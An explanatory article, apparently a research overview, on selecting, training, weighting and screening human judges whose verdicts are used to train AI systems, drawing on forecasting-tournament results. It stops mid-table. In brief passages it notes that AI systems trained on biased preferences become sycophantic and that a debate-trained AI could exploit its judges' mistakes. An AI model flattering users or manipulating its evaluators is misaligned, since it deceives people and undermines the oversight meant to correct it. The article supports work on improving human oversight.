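# Selecting, training, weighting and supervising human judges in large-scale feedback systems

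## What human judges are for and what makes one good

In AI development, human judges are people who evaluate what an AI system produces. A judge may compare two answers to the same question, mark a claim as true or false, or read an argument between two AI systems and decide which one is right. Technical papers more often call them annotators, labelers or raters. Developers use judges' verdicts to train and test AI systems, so a mistake that judges make often enough can become a regular fault in the finished system.

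Choosing and managing judges is therefore a practical problem, and an old one. Forecasting tournaments, examiner training and crowdsourcing have all produced methods for finding good judges, improving their judgment and deciding how much each person's verdict should count.

### How human judgments enter AI development

The best-known use of human judges is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which trains an AI system using a model of human preferences between its answers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the procedure into four steps. Judges rank several answers to the same prompt by some criterion, such as which is less harmful. If several judges ranked the same answers, the developer combines their rankings, perhaps by majority vote. The developer then uses the results to build a reward model, which can score any answer, including those no person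 has read. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the AI system towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

The reward model usually rests on an assumption from the statistics of paired comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, set it out as the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. If r(A) and r(B) are the hidden scores of two answers, then

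P(judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a lead of one point gives 73 percent, and a lead of two points gives 88 percent. Training finds the scores that make the judges' actual choices most likely. The formula allows for occasional mistakes by judges, because it gives the lower-scoring answer some chance of being chosen. But it has no term for a preference that most judges share for a bad reason. If they tend to pick the longer answer, length raises the score and the AI system learns to write longer answers. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists wordiness and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them at the expense of the truth) among the biases that pass from preference data into finished models.

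In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a human judge reads the exchange and decides which system wins. Developers can then train both systems to win, much as they train systems to play Go. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) gives the example of choosing a holiday, where one system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska side objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali side replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge needs to follow the exchange but does not need to have thought of passports. Proponents hope that true and useful answers win when both sides argue as well as possible. Experimenters often compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for a single answer, which may be wrong, and no opponent points out the flaws.

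A third use of human verdicts is to check automated judges, which are language models instructed to rate or compare answers. Developers need some evidence that these ratings can be trusted. For *NewsBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI answers about the news, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues had senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals define editorial standards. Subject specialists labelled about 2,500 items by those standards, and the senior group settled contested cases. The team then revised the automated judges' instructions until the judges' verdicts matched the experts' closely enough, and tested the judges on new items. Other checks are much smaller. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), three graduate students each labelled 50 items per task, and the automated judges passed a statistical test of whether they could replace one of the students.

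### What automated judges leave to people

Automated judges now do much of the routine rating, in large part because they cost less. Lambert, in *Lecture 7* of a course on RLHF, puts one human preference label at $1 to $10 or more and the same label from an AI model at under a cent. Lambert says that AI feedback has become the default, and that the better combinations of human and AI feedback send most items to AI models and the hard ones to people. AI models have largely taken over writing example answers, but people are still needed to establish the correct answers for benchmarks. Academic studies find AI preference labels about as good as human ones, yet the leading companies guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Outsiders do not know the exact balance of human and AI feedback in the latest models.

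On some tasks automated judges agree with people about as well as people agree with one another, but even the best of them deviate systematically from human verdicts, as *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) notes in reviewing earlier work. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026) cites a fairly modest result from software engineering: AI models could replace 9 to 33 percent of the manual labelling without a significant change in agreement, provided the model's confidence determined which items went to people.

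The market for expert judges has grown. Mercor, a company that recruits specialists for AI developers, hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes how people on such platforms write difficult prompts, evaluate the reasoning of AI systems and grade their output.

A study's result can depend heavily on a small number of human ratings. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) calculates how many human ratings a study needs when it also has cheap AI ratings of every item. If the AI ratings account for 70 percent of the variance in the human ones, 65 human ratings and 2,000 AI ratings give the same precision as 200 human ratings alone. At least 60 human ratings are needed, however many AI ratings are added. With the 2,000 AI ratings, each human rating provides the precision of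 about three. The method also treats the human ratings as the gold standard, so any bias the judges have carries over into the result.

### Irving and Askell's proposal

Irving and Askell, both then at OpenAI, argued that if developers train AI on human answers, somebody has to run experiments on people to find out whether they give good answers. AI systems could not yet hold a serious debate in ordinary language, so they proposed starting with human debaters as well as human judges, which would let social scientists begin without waiting for the technology.

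Irving and Askell took forecasting as their model. Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project had found amateurs who predicted world events better than their peers and better than many professionals. It called those in the top 2 percent in a given year superforecasters. Their skill lasted, came from methods others could practise, and grew when they worked in teams. Irving and Askell hoped a similar programme could find, train or assemble "superjudges", whose verdicts would be good enough that an AI system trained to persuade them would end up telling the truth.

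Nobody knew how many human judgments it would take to align a very capable AI system, but Irving and Askell could not rule out needing thousands to tens of thousands of people and millions to tens of millions of short interactions, or about a thousand per person. Recruiting that many people no longer looks unrealistic, since Mercor's hiring in 2025 alone falls within that range. At Lambert's prices, ten million labels would cost between $10 million and $100 million, though reading a debate takes longer than comparing two answers. The harder question is whether so many people can judge well enough. Irving and Askell suggested training the judges, having them judge one another's reasoning, and giving the better ones more weight or a supervisory role. They warned that reliable ways of telling good judges from bad might not exist, and that any filter could introduce a bias of its own. *Cognitive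 Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that credits their paper, lists confidence weighting, pooling and discussion between judges as open problems.

Judge quality matters so much in debate because debate may amplify both a judge's strengths and weaknesses. A strong judge can follow an argument he or she could never have constructed, check it against a few facts, and drop a prejudice once the honest side exposes it. Debate then yields better answers than the judge could reach alone. A weak judge accepts bad evidence that suits an existing belief, so the winning strategy is to supply such evidence, and training makes the AI system better at supplying it. If debate does amplify both, it should work for judges above some level of ability and fail for those below it, a pattern that has been called threshold behaviour.

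Irving and Askell said that this model "is only intuition". The region between success and failure could be very wide. The threshold could also differ from question to question, so that even strong judges fall below it on many questions. They also didn't know whether people are above or below it. For majority votes, a threshold follows from Condorcet's theorem. If 101 independent judges are each right 55 percent of the time, the majority is right about 84 percent of the time, but this drops to about 16 percent if each judge is right 45 percent of the time. Irving and Askell offered no such derivation for debate, where the debaters adapt to the judge. A person who sees through clumsy liars may still be fooled by skilled ones, so a test with weak debaters will overstate that person's ability.

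### Measuring a judge

To test a judge, an experimenter needs items whose correct verdict, or ground truth, has been established independently of the judges under test. An item is any single thing that a judge evaluates, such as an answer, a pair of answers or a debate. A gold question is an item with a known correct verdict that an organisation uses to test judges. Accuracy is the share of items on which a judge gives the correct verdict.

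Known answers are scarce for the questions where human judges matter most. Irving and Askell pointed out that where a source of truth exists, developers can train on it directly and don't need debate. They suggested starting with questions whose answers the experimenter knows but the judge doesn't. This doesn't settle whether skill on those questions carries over to questions nobody can check.

In many procedures, judges state how confident they are along with their verdict. A judge is well calibrated if the stated confidence matches the share of verdicts that prove correct, so that verdicts given with 80 percent confidence are right about 80 percent of the time. Calibration alone does not make a judge useful. In a set of debates where each side is right half the time, a judge who always answers "50 percent" is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which side is right.

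The Brier score takes account of both calibration and the ability to tell right from wrong. It is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), averaged over questions, and lower is better. Suppose a judge reads three debates and puts the probability that Red is right at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Red turns out to be right, right and wrong. The squared differences are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.36, and the average is about 0.14. Another judge backs Red every time with complete certainty and gets 0, 0 and 1, an average of 0.33. Both have an accuracy of two in three, yet the overconfident judge does worse than someone who says 0.5 every time and scores 0.25. (Some forecasting studies add up the squared errors for both possible outcomes, which doubles these figures.)

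Bias is error that leans one way across items, and noise is error that scatters. Averaging over judges reduces only the noise. If judges rate answers half a point too high on average, with a random scatter of one point, the expected squared error of one rating is 0.5² + 1² = 1.25. Averaging the ratings of 25 independent judges lowers it to 0.29, but with a thousand judges it is still about 0.25, almost all of it from bias. Lambert passes on a rule of thumb that human preference data is noisier but less biased than AI preference data. Humans still make systematic errors, which AISI treats as a research problem in its own right and blames on limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots, among other things. Judges with the same blind spot make correlated errors, meaning that they go wrong together more often than they would by chance.

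Where developers have no known answers, they often fall back on agreement, the rate at which judges give the same verdict. Raw agreement flatters the judges when one verdict is very common, so researchers correct it for chance. For two judges the usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two judges mark 100 answers as safe or harmful. Both say "safe" to 85 and "harmful" to 5, and they split on the other 10, five each way. They agree on 90 percent of the answers. But each says "safe" 90 percent of the time, and two people labelling at random at those rates would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement, giving (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, which is much weaker agreement than the 90 percent suggests. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to larger groups. Wilde and colleagues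 used it to check their guidelines, and agreement on how to classify a news source rose from 0.74 to 0.82 after they refined the wording.

A perfect kappa doesn't show that judges are accurate. Suppose judges see 100 pairs of answers in random order, and the longer answer is correct in 60. Two judges who always pick the longer answer will have a kappa of 1 but an accuracy of 60 percent. Something similar happened in an informal debate about computer science that Irving and Askell ran. The lay judge misunderstood the question and picked the liar, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. Other judges who misunderstood the question in the same way would have agreed with that judge.

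The problem recurs with automated judges. Kim objects that high agreement with experts does not show that the machine is rating the same quality they are. Average agreement can also hide large differences. In a study that Kim cites, agreement between experts and an AI model ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 (weighted kappa) across 21 aspects of empathic communication.

The level of agreement between two judges puts an upper limit on their average accuracy. On a yes-or-no item with a correct answer, two judges who disagree cannot both be right, so if they differ on 20 percent of items, their average accuracy is at most 90 percent. Low agreement on such items is therefore good evidence of bad judging. High agreement only weakly suggests that the judges are good.

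### Correct answers and questions of value

All these tests of accuracy assume that a correct answer exists. Sometimes one clearly does, as in Liu and colleagues' example of someone asking who the South African president is. One AI system names Jacob Zuma, and the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that officeholders change. A judge who preferred the Zuma answer would be wrong. In the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, the examples include which of two poems is better and which tone is kinder. For questions like these, accuracy is undefined until someone decides whose opinion counts as correct.

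Coyne argues that what makes a judge good depends on the role the developer gives them. If judges are there to extend the developer's own views to new cases, the developer can write gold questions and overrule anyone who departs from them. If judges supply evidence about a fact, their agreement suggests that they have converged on something real. But if the developer wants to know what a community thinks, or grants a representative group the authority to decide, measures of agreement are out of place. The group may have real differences of opinion, and dropping the judges who disagree would falsify the result.

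Many items mix facts and values. Whether an answer about a medicine is harmful depends on what the drug does and on how much risk people should be free to take. Irving and Askell thought that developers cannot cleanly separate facts from values, and they expected some disagreements to remain however much people reflected. Coyne advises splitting the judging task into dimensions where possible and treating each on its own terms. A gold question can then test whether the judge understands what the drug does, but not whether the judge has the right attitude to risk.

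## What forecasting tournaments found about good judges

Forecasts about world politics mostly avoid the difficulty over values, because anyone can score them against what happened. For example, people gave probabilities that Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012, and once that date had passed, those probabilities could be scored. Forecasting therefore let researchers look for good judges among thousands of strangers and check against events whether the people they picked were accurate.

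### The Good Judgment Project

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran four yearly forecasting tournaments between 2011 and 2015. Five university groups competed to make the most accurate probability forecasts. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, 2023) reports a total of over 20,000 forecasters, 500 questions and a million forecasts. The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won easily. Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* reports that IARPA stopped funding the other university groups after the second year.

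The project also ran experiments on its own volunteers, and these matter more for choosing judges than its victory does. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years. The project recruited through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. Applicants needed a university degree and had to take about two hours of psychological and political tests. Most were American (76 percent) and male (83 percent), and almost two thirds had some postgraduate training. Those who answered at least 25 questions received $150 for the first year and $250 for the second, regardless of accuracy, which was rewarded only with a place on a leader board.

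In year 1, the project randomly assigned each volunteer to one of two kinds of training or to none, and to one of four ways of working: alone, alone but able to see other people's forecasts, in a team of up to 25, or in a prediction market, where traders bet on outcomes. In year 2, it kept the more effective arrangements and limited teams to 15 people. It then put the five best forecasters from each of the twelve year 1 conditions into five elite teams. These 60 people were the first superforecasters. Because the project chose them by performance rather than at random, the effect of putting them in elite teams is much harder to interpret.

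The table gives average Brier scores in year 2 for questions that stayed open at least a month. The scores are on the doubled scale, which runs from 0 to 2, so someone who answers 50 percent to every yes-or-no question gets 0.50.

| Condition in year 2 | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
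| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle two weeks, training lowered the scores of people working alone by 8 percent, and teamwork without training lowered scores by 18 percent. Superforecasters scored 32 percent below ordinary trained teams. These are raw averages, and forecasters picked their own questions, so differences in question choice may explain some of the gaps. In their main statistical tests, Mellers and colleagues compared people's scores within each question. The year 2 results imply a margin of error of a little under half the estimated effect for training and about a quarter for teamwork. The margin for teamwork is probably too narrow, because the analysis treated teammates' scores as independent, although teammates influenced one another.

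Even the best methods failed on some questions. One was whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would turn deadly by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20 percent, the historical rate for a four-month period, and sensibly lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44, about what a constant forecast of 15 percent would have produced. Untrained people working alone did better, scoring 1.31, so ranking forecasters on this question alone would have favoured the wrong people.

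### Less than an hour of training

Each training module took about 45 minutes in year 1, and the project designed every later version to take no more than an hour. Scenario training taught forecasters to imagine more possible futures, draw decision trees and check that the probabilities of competing outcomes did not add up to more than one. Probability training taught them to start from how often the event had happened in a reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases. It also taught them to average estimates from polls, models and expert panels, and warned them about overconfidence and favouring evidence that confirms a belief. The modules included questions to check their understanding.

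Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, measured the effect of the training in all four years. The abstract reports that it improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 percent, but the improvement in year 2, the best year, was 12 percent. In year 1, probability training improved scores by 10 percent and scenario training by 11 percent. The merged training improved them by 6 percent in year 3 and 7 percent in year 4. These last two estimates are rough because each group had only about a hundred people, and the true effect could have been close to zero or nearly double the estimate. The analysis also excluded anyone who had answered 30 questions or fewer, so the groups were no longer exactly as randomly assigned. Still, improvement in all four years is a good result for an hour of training.

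It is hard to tell which part of the training improved forecasts. In year 4, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used. Forecasts that relied on comparison classes (also called reference classes) had an average Brier score of 0.17, against 0.26 for the next best principle, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. But Kokotajlo (2019), in a longer post with the same title, suggests that questions with a good reference class may be easier. Forecasters who ticked "post-mortem" did badly, presumably because people hold post-mortems after their failures. A political science module, added in year 3, showed no comparable benefit.

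Forecasters who came back for another year were not significantly more accurate than newcomers. Forecasters who revisited the same question more often were more accurate in three of the four years. Training seems to have encouraged forecasters to revisit questions in some years, which would explain part of its effect on accuracy, though Kokotajlo reads the evidence as showing that training also improved accuracy directly.

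### Working in teams

Teamwork helped more than training did. Kokotajlo quotes Tetlock's figure that teams were on average 23 percent more accurate than individuals. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that teams had an advantage in all four years.

In year 1, people who worked alone did better if they could see the spread of other people's forecasts, even without any conversation. Team members, who could share articles, explain their reasons and criticise one another's, did better still. Those who wrote more comments were somewhat more accurate (a correlation of about 0.2).

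Besides a discussion forum, the project gave teams extra instruction in demanding evidence, explaining forecasts and criticising constructively, because groups often converge too quickly on a shared opinion. The experiment measured the combined effect of teamwork and this instruction, so an organisation that copied only the forum might benefit less.

### Did superforecasters regress to the mean?

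When an organisation picks the top scorers from a large group, some of them will have been lucky. Luck doesn't carry over, so their average score should fall back towards everyone else's in the next round, an effect called regression to the mean. Mellers and colleagues (2014) found no evidence of it among the superforecasters. In *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*, Mellers and colleagues (2015) wrote that superforecasters had not regressed to the mean for two years in a row, and the 2019 chapter repeats the claim.

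The results for individuals are less impressive. Kokotajlo cites two figures from the book *Superforecasting*. Across all forecasters, accuracy in one year had a correlation of 0.65 with accuracy in the next, and about 70 percent of superforecasters stayed in the top 2 percent from year to year. Kokotajlo describes the result as including "some regression to the mean".

With a correlation of 0.65 between years, the top group's average score has to move closer to the overall mean in year 2 unless something else keeps it high. If scores in both years follow a bell curve, the top 2 percent in year 1 would average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread). In year 2 they should average 0.65 × 2.4, or about 1.6. That is still excellent but below the cut-off for the top 2 percent, and only about 27 percent of the group should keep their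 rank, compared with the reported 70 percent.

Superforecasters therefore held their position much better than the general correlation would predict. One reason may be that scores at the very top don't follow a bell curve. Another may be that, between the two measurements, the project gave superforecasters a title and put them in teams with one another, which could have improved their performance enough to offset the luck they lost. If so, the group's steady average doesn't show that the first year's ranking was free of luck, and an organisation that promotes its best judges without improving their conditions should expect their performance to fall somewhat.

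The correlation of 0.65 is an imperfect measure of lasting skill. Most returning forecasters stayed in the same condition, so some may have scored well twice because they were in a team both times. On the other hand, Kokotajlo points out that volunteers fall ill, have children or lose interest, which makes their results less consistent than those of full-time staff might be.

### Selection and elite teams

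The project did not run a simple experiment that could have separated the effect of choosing good forecasters from the effect of putting them together: randomly keeping half of the 60 superforecasters in ordinary teams. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in a paper also called *Bias, Information, Noise*, acknowledge that this part of the programme had no control group. They compared superforecasters with ordinary trained teams, whose members were less talented and also had less talented teammates.

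The indirect evidence suggests that both effects were real. Accuracy persisted across forecasters in general, most of whom never joined an elite team, so some of the skill is probably individual. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) links this skill to reasoning ability, political knowledge, open-mindedness and other traits that a recruiter could try to test for in advance.

Superforecasters also worked much harder than members of regular teams. In year 2 they answered an average of 95 questions, against 61, and made 7.8 forecasts per question, against 1.6. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* reports that they were also more likely to share relevant news and question their teammates. They must have brought some of this diligence with them, since frequent updating was the strongest behavioural predictor of accuracy across the whole project. But being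 named superforecasters and working with one another probably encouraged it. In 2015 Mellers and colleagues concluded that superforecasters were "partly discovered and partly created", which seems right, although nobody knows how much of each.

If selection accounts for most of the gain, an organisation can pick its best judges and let them work alone. If most of the gain comes from the elite teams, the organisation has to build such teams and give their members time to talk, which costs far more per verdict.

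The "top forecaster" label does not guarantee strong performance outside the original project. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* describes a later contest, CSET Foretell, in which another team's relative Brier score was four times better than that of the designated "top forecaster" team.

### Bias, information and noise

Forecasters may score better because they have stopped leaning in one direction, learned more about the question or become less erratic. Scores alone don't show which of these happened, so Satopää and colleagues built a statistical model, known as BIN, to distinguish them.

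They explain the idea with a coin. A researcher tosses a fair coin twice, and forecasters give the probability of two heads. With no clues, the right answer is 0.25. Someone who sees the first toss should say 0 after tails and 0.5 after heads. In their model, this variation is information because it is correlated with the outcome. If the forecaster sees the first toss but wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the forecasts become 0 and 0.6. These are too high on average, and the excess is bias. If the forecaster watches an unrelated coin by mistake, the forecasts are again 0 or 0.5 and have the right average, but their variation is noise because it has no connection with the outcome.

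On the 0-to-1 Brier scale, where lower is better, the well-informed forecaster averages 0.125 and the biased one 0.13. The noisy forecaster averages 0.25, which is worse than the 0.19 someone would average by ignoring all the coins and giving a probability of 0.25 every time.

For real events, the model assumes a hidden quantity Z\* that sums up everything relevant, and the event happens if Z\* is above zero. Each forecaster has an imperfect reading of it, Z. Both follow bell curves, and Z\* has a variance of 1. Then

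bias = mean(Z) − mean(Z\*)

information = covariance(Z, Z\*)

noise = variance(Z) − covariance(Z, Z\*)

Covariance measures how far two quantities move together. Information runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the available clues would settle the question. The researchers assume that forecasters turn the reading into a probability without knowing about their own bias and noise. This assumption is essential because forecasters who knew about their bias and noise would correct for them, and the researchers could not then detect either from the forecasts.

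Satopää and colleagues applied the model to yes-or-no questions open for at most 180 days, using forecasts made 30 days before the answer was known. They coded every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo, which happened about a fifth of the time. Most groups overestimated the chance of change. On the 0-to-1 scale, trained teams scored 0.14 and superforecasters 0.08 on the same questions. The next table shows how much each kind of improvement contributed, as a percentage of the comparison group's expected Brier score. The effect of reducing noise depends on how much bias and information there is, so the researchers averaged each contribution over every possible order of the changes.

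| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals: trained against untrained | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Trained people: teams against individuals | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Superforecasters against trained teams | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

Noise reduction accounts for nearly all of the benefit of training and about half of the superforecasters' lead over trained teams. Training lowered noise by 0.21, with a 95 percent credible interval (the range that probably contains the true value, if the model is right) of 0.13 to 0.29. Its effects on bias and information were close to zero. Compared with trained teams, superforecasters had 0.37 less noise (0.21 to 0.55) and 0.15 more information (0.10 to 0.22). It is uncertain whether they were also less biased, since the interval for that difference runs from −0.26 to 0.35.

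The project's founders had not expected this. They had designed the training to correct biases and had portrayed superforecasters as people who spotted clues others missed. Satopää and colleagues now suspect that "discipline may matter more than creativity".

"Noise" has a broad meaning here, though. The model counts overconfidence as noise, although many people would call a habit of exaggeration a bias. It also gives each group a single figure for bias, so if one forecaster always leans high and another always leans low, their errors can cancel in the average and appear as noise. An organisation that kept records on each judge could correct both. Satopää and colleagues tested the model on simulated data and in a small experiment, but they accept that the noise figure might still contain systematic errors that the model misses.

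How much an organisation gains from reducing noise depends on how it uses the judgments. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) found that simple averaging also works almost entirely by reducing noise. Training that only makes judges steadier will therefore add little if the organisation already averages many verdicts on each item, but it will add more where a single verdict decides. This fits AI Impacts' account of the project, in which the formula for combining forecasts helped ordinary forecasters most and did little for superforecasters because they were already so good.

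About ten days before a question closed, superforecasters became more biased than regular teams because they pushed small probabilities too close to zero. Satopää and colleagues suspect that competition for rank was the cause. If a forecaster believes that an event has a 5 percent chance, reporting 0.05 gives an expected Brier score of 0.0475, while reporting 0.005 gives a worse one, 0.0495. But the lower forecast scores slightly better whenever the event doesn't happen, which is 95 percent of the time, so someone who cares only about coming first may report it anyway. A developer who rewards only its top-ranked judges could encourage the same behaviour.

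### How far the precedent reaches

The Good Judgment Project drew its superforecasters from volunteers who took two hours of tests for pay that did not depend on accuracy. Only 7 percent dropped out in the first year and 3 percent in the second. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* suggests that such people may do better through effort alone. A contractor paid a fixed sum per label has a reason to hurry. The top 2 percent of a paid workforce may be less capable than the top 2 percent of these volunteers, and no result from the tournaments shows otherwise.

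The questions were also unusually convenient, since they stayed open for 102 days on average and every one that counted was eventually resolved. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) advise organisers with enough resources to start with thousands of forecasters, ask at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and then pick the top 2 percent. An AI developer with gold questions could do the same in days, so in that respect good judges should be easier to find than good forecasters.

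Gold questions help only if skill on them carries over to questions nobody can check. In the tournaments, people who did well on one region or type of question tended to do well on others, and a single underlying factor explained much of the variation. But all the questions concerned near-term politics and economics. In Tetlock's earlier research, experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years out, and AI Impacts warns that the project's results may not extend to distant events or technological change. The results are even weaker evidence about skills such as finding the flaw in a proof.

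Forecasters also received repeated, unambiguous feedback through their Brier scores. Mellers and colleagues observe that earlier studies had found good calibration in meteorologists predicting rain, expert bridge players and racetrack bettors, who all get this kind of feedback. Even with it, the volunteers were overconfident when they claimed certainty. Their forecasts of 100 percent in the first fifth of the time a question was open were right only about 70 percent of the time. People paid to compare pairs of essays may never learn which of their judgments were wrong, so they have less chance to correct such overconfidence.

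The forecasters also had no opponent that studied their particular mistakes and adjusted its arguments to exploit them, although governments may have misled them along with everyone else. An AI system that learns to win debates could tailor its arguments to its judges' mistakes.

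## Screening candidates

The Good Judgment Project took most of a year to identify its superforecasters. An organisation recruiting judges has to decide much faster, often about people whose past work it has never seen. It can look at their qualifications, give them a general reasoning test, or have them judge a sample of items with known answers. The sample best predicts how well they will judge, if it has enough good items.

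### Writing the test

Irving and Askell, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, listed what an experimenter needs for a useful study of debate judges, and most of the list also applies to entry tests. A test item needs an answer that the tester knows and the candidate doesn't, a plausible wrong answer, and some facts that the candidate can check. If two debaters have watched a coin land and the judge hasn't, the judge has nothing to check and can only guess whom to believe.

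They tried out a game that meets most of these conditions. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and one of them lies about it. The judge can't see the photograph, but each debater may reveal a single pixel at the end. Photographs provide an endless supply of items whose answers are certain. But the judge can also ask both debaters to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, which is much harder for a liar. A candidate who found this trick would score well and might still be poor at evaluating arguments. Giving candidates finished transcripts removes the problem, because candidates then can't question the debaters.

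Tests for specialists need different material. In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman, McBride and colleagues tested 123 specialists in health, ecology and biosecurity, using questions from sources such as regulatory databases and unpublished experiments. Unpublished results are especially useful because candidates can't look them up or get them from an AI model. Burgman and colleagues recommend asking the kinds of questions that experts will face in the job. Someone who will check medical answers written by AI should therefore be tested on real answers with realistic mistakes, rather than on medical facts.

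Mistakes in the answer key make good and bad candidates look more alike. Suppose the key is wrong on 10 percent of yes-or-no items, at random. A judge who is right 75 percent of the time will score 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70 percent, and one who is right 65 percent of the time will score 62 percent, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 8. Errors that follow a common misconception do more harm, because candidates who don't share it lose marks. At least two people who haven't seen the key should work out the answers independently, and the tester should drop any item they can't settle.

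A trial run shows which items are useful. Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, use item response theory, the statistical method behind many standardised exams. In its basic form,

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β + αθ)))

Here θ is the candidate's skill, β is how easy the item is, and α is how sharply it separates strong candidates from weak ones. The item's information about a candidate is α²P(1 − P), where P is the candidate's chance of getting it right. An item is therefore about five times as informative when that chance is 50 percent as when it is 95 percent. If α is negative, weak candidates do better on the item than strong ones, and the answer key may well be wrong.

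Merkle and colleagues adapt the method to scores on whole cognitive tests and let a computer choose the next test for each person. They want good forecasters to take more tests than bad ones, since there is little point in measuring precisely how bad someone is. But the method needs a large, representative trial group, and they describe their first group of 170 people as small for the purpose.

The tester should also set aside some items at random before anyone sees the test. Fresh items are needed to give candidates a second attempt and to check whether those who passed are as good as their scores suggested.

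### How long the test should be

Suppose that half the candidates would judge 75 percent of items correctly in the long run and the other half 65 percent. The test has 20 items and a pass mark of 16. For a judge with accuracy p,

P(pass) = Σ C(20, k) p^k (1 − p)^(20−k), for k from 16 to 20

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of 20. The better judges pass 41 percent of the time and the weaker ones 12 percent. Of those who pass, 0.415 / (0.415 + 0.118), or 78 percent, are the better kind. But the test has rejected 59 percent of the good candidates.

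Lowering the pass mark lets in more of the good candidates and far more of the weak ones. Lengthening the test makes it possible to keep out the same share of weak candidates while accepting many more good ones:

| Items | Pass mark | Better judges who pass | Weaker judges who pass | Better judges among those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 41% | 12% | 78% |
| 20 | 14 | 79% | 42% | 65% |
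| 50 | 37 | 64% | 12% | 85% |
| 100 | 71 | 85% | 12% | 87% |

The pass mark is a lower percentage in longer tests because luck affects the scores less. Keeping it at 80 percent on a 100-item test would exclude almost all the weaker judges, but also 85 percent of the better ones, because their true accuracy is below 80 percent.

Rejecting good candidates matters more when they are scarce. To fill 100 places with the 20-item test, the organisation would need about 375 candidates, who would answer 7,500 items in total, and 78 of those hired would be good judges. With the 100-item test, it would need only 205 candidates, but they would answer 20,500 items, and 87 of those hired would be good judges. The short test is more efficient for general work with plenty of applicants. A developer looking for tax lawyers who speak Finnish would have too few candidates to reject more than half of the good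 ones.

The mix of candidates matters even more than the number. If only one in five candidates is the better kind, 47 percent of those who pass the 20-item test will be. Allowing three attempts with fresh items raises a weak candidate's chance of passing at least once from 12 percent to 31 percent. Reusing the same items would presumably raise it further.

Regression to the mean affects entry tests too. In the evenly mixed pool, those who pass the 20-item test score 84 percent on average, but their average true accuracy is only 73 percent. A simple formula predicts how far scores will fall on a retest:

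expected retest score = pool average + reliability × (test score − pool average)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between candidates. In this pool it is 0.19 for a 20-item test and 0.55 for a 100-item test. The pool average is 70 percent, so someone who scores 84 percent on the 20-item test should expect about 70 + 0.19 × 14, or 73 percent, on a retest.

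Reliability is so low here partly because the candidates differ little in true accuracy. If their true accuracy had a standard deviation of 15 points instead of 5, the same 20 items would have a reliability of about 0.7. An organisation can estimate the reliability of its own test by giving a group of candidates two sets of items and correlating the scores.

### What predicts good judgment

An entry test takes time to write, so designers may want to screen candidates with information that is easier to collect. In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) collected 89 correlations between forecasting accuracy and possible predictors of it. The median correlation, excluding those for past accuracy, was 0.20, so a typical predictor accounts for 4 percent of the variation in accuracy.

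They also compared predictors directly among 515 forecasters who had worked alone in the Good Judgment Project. In the table, a positive correlation means that a higher score goes with better accuracy. For an organisation that keeps the top half of candidates on a measure, the last column gives the share of those kept who would also be in the top half for accuracy, assuming that the measure and accuracy both follow bell curves. Picking at random would give 50 percent.

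| Measure | Correlation with accuracy | In the top half for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
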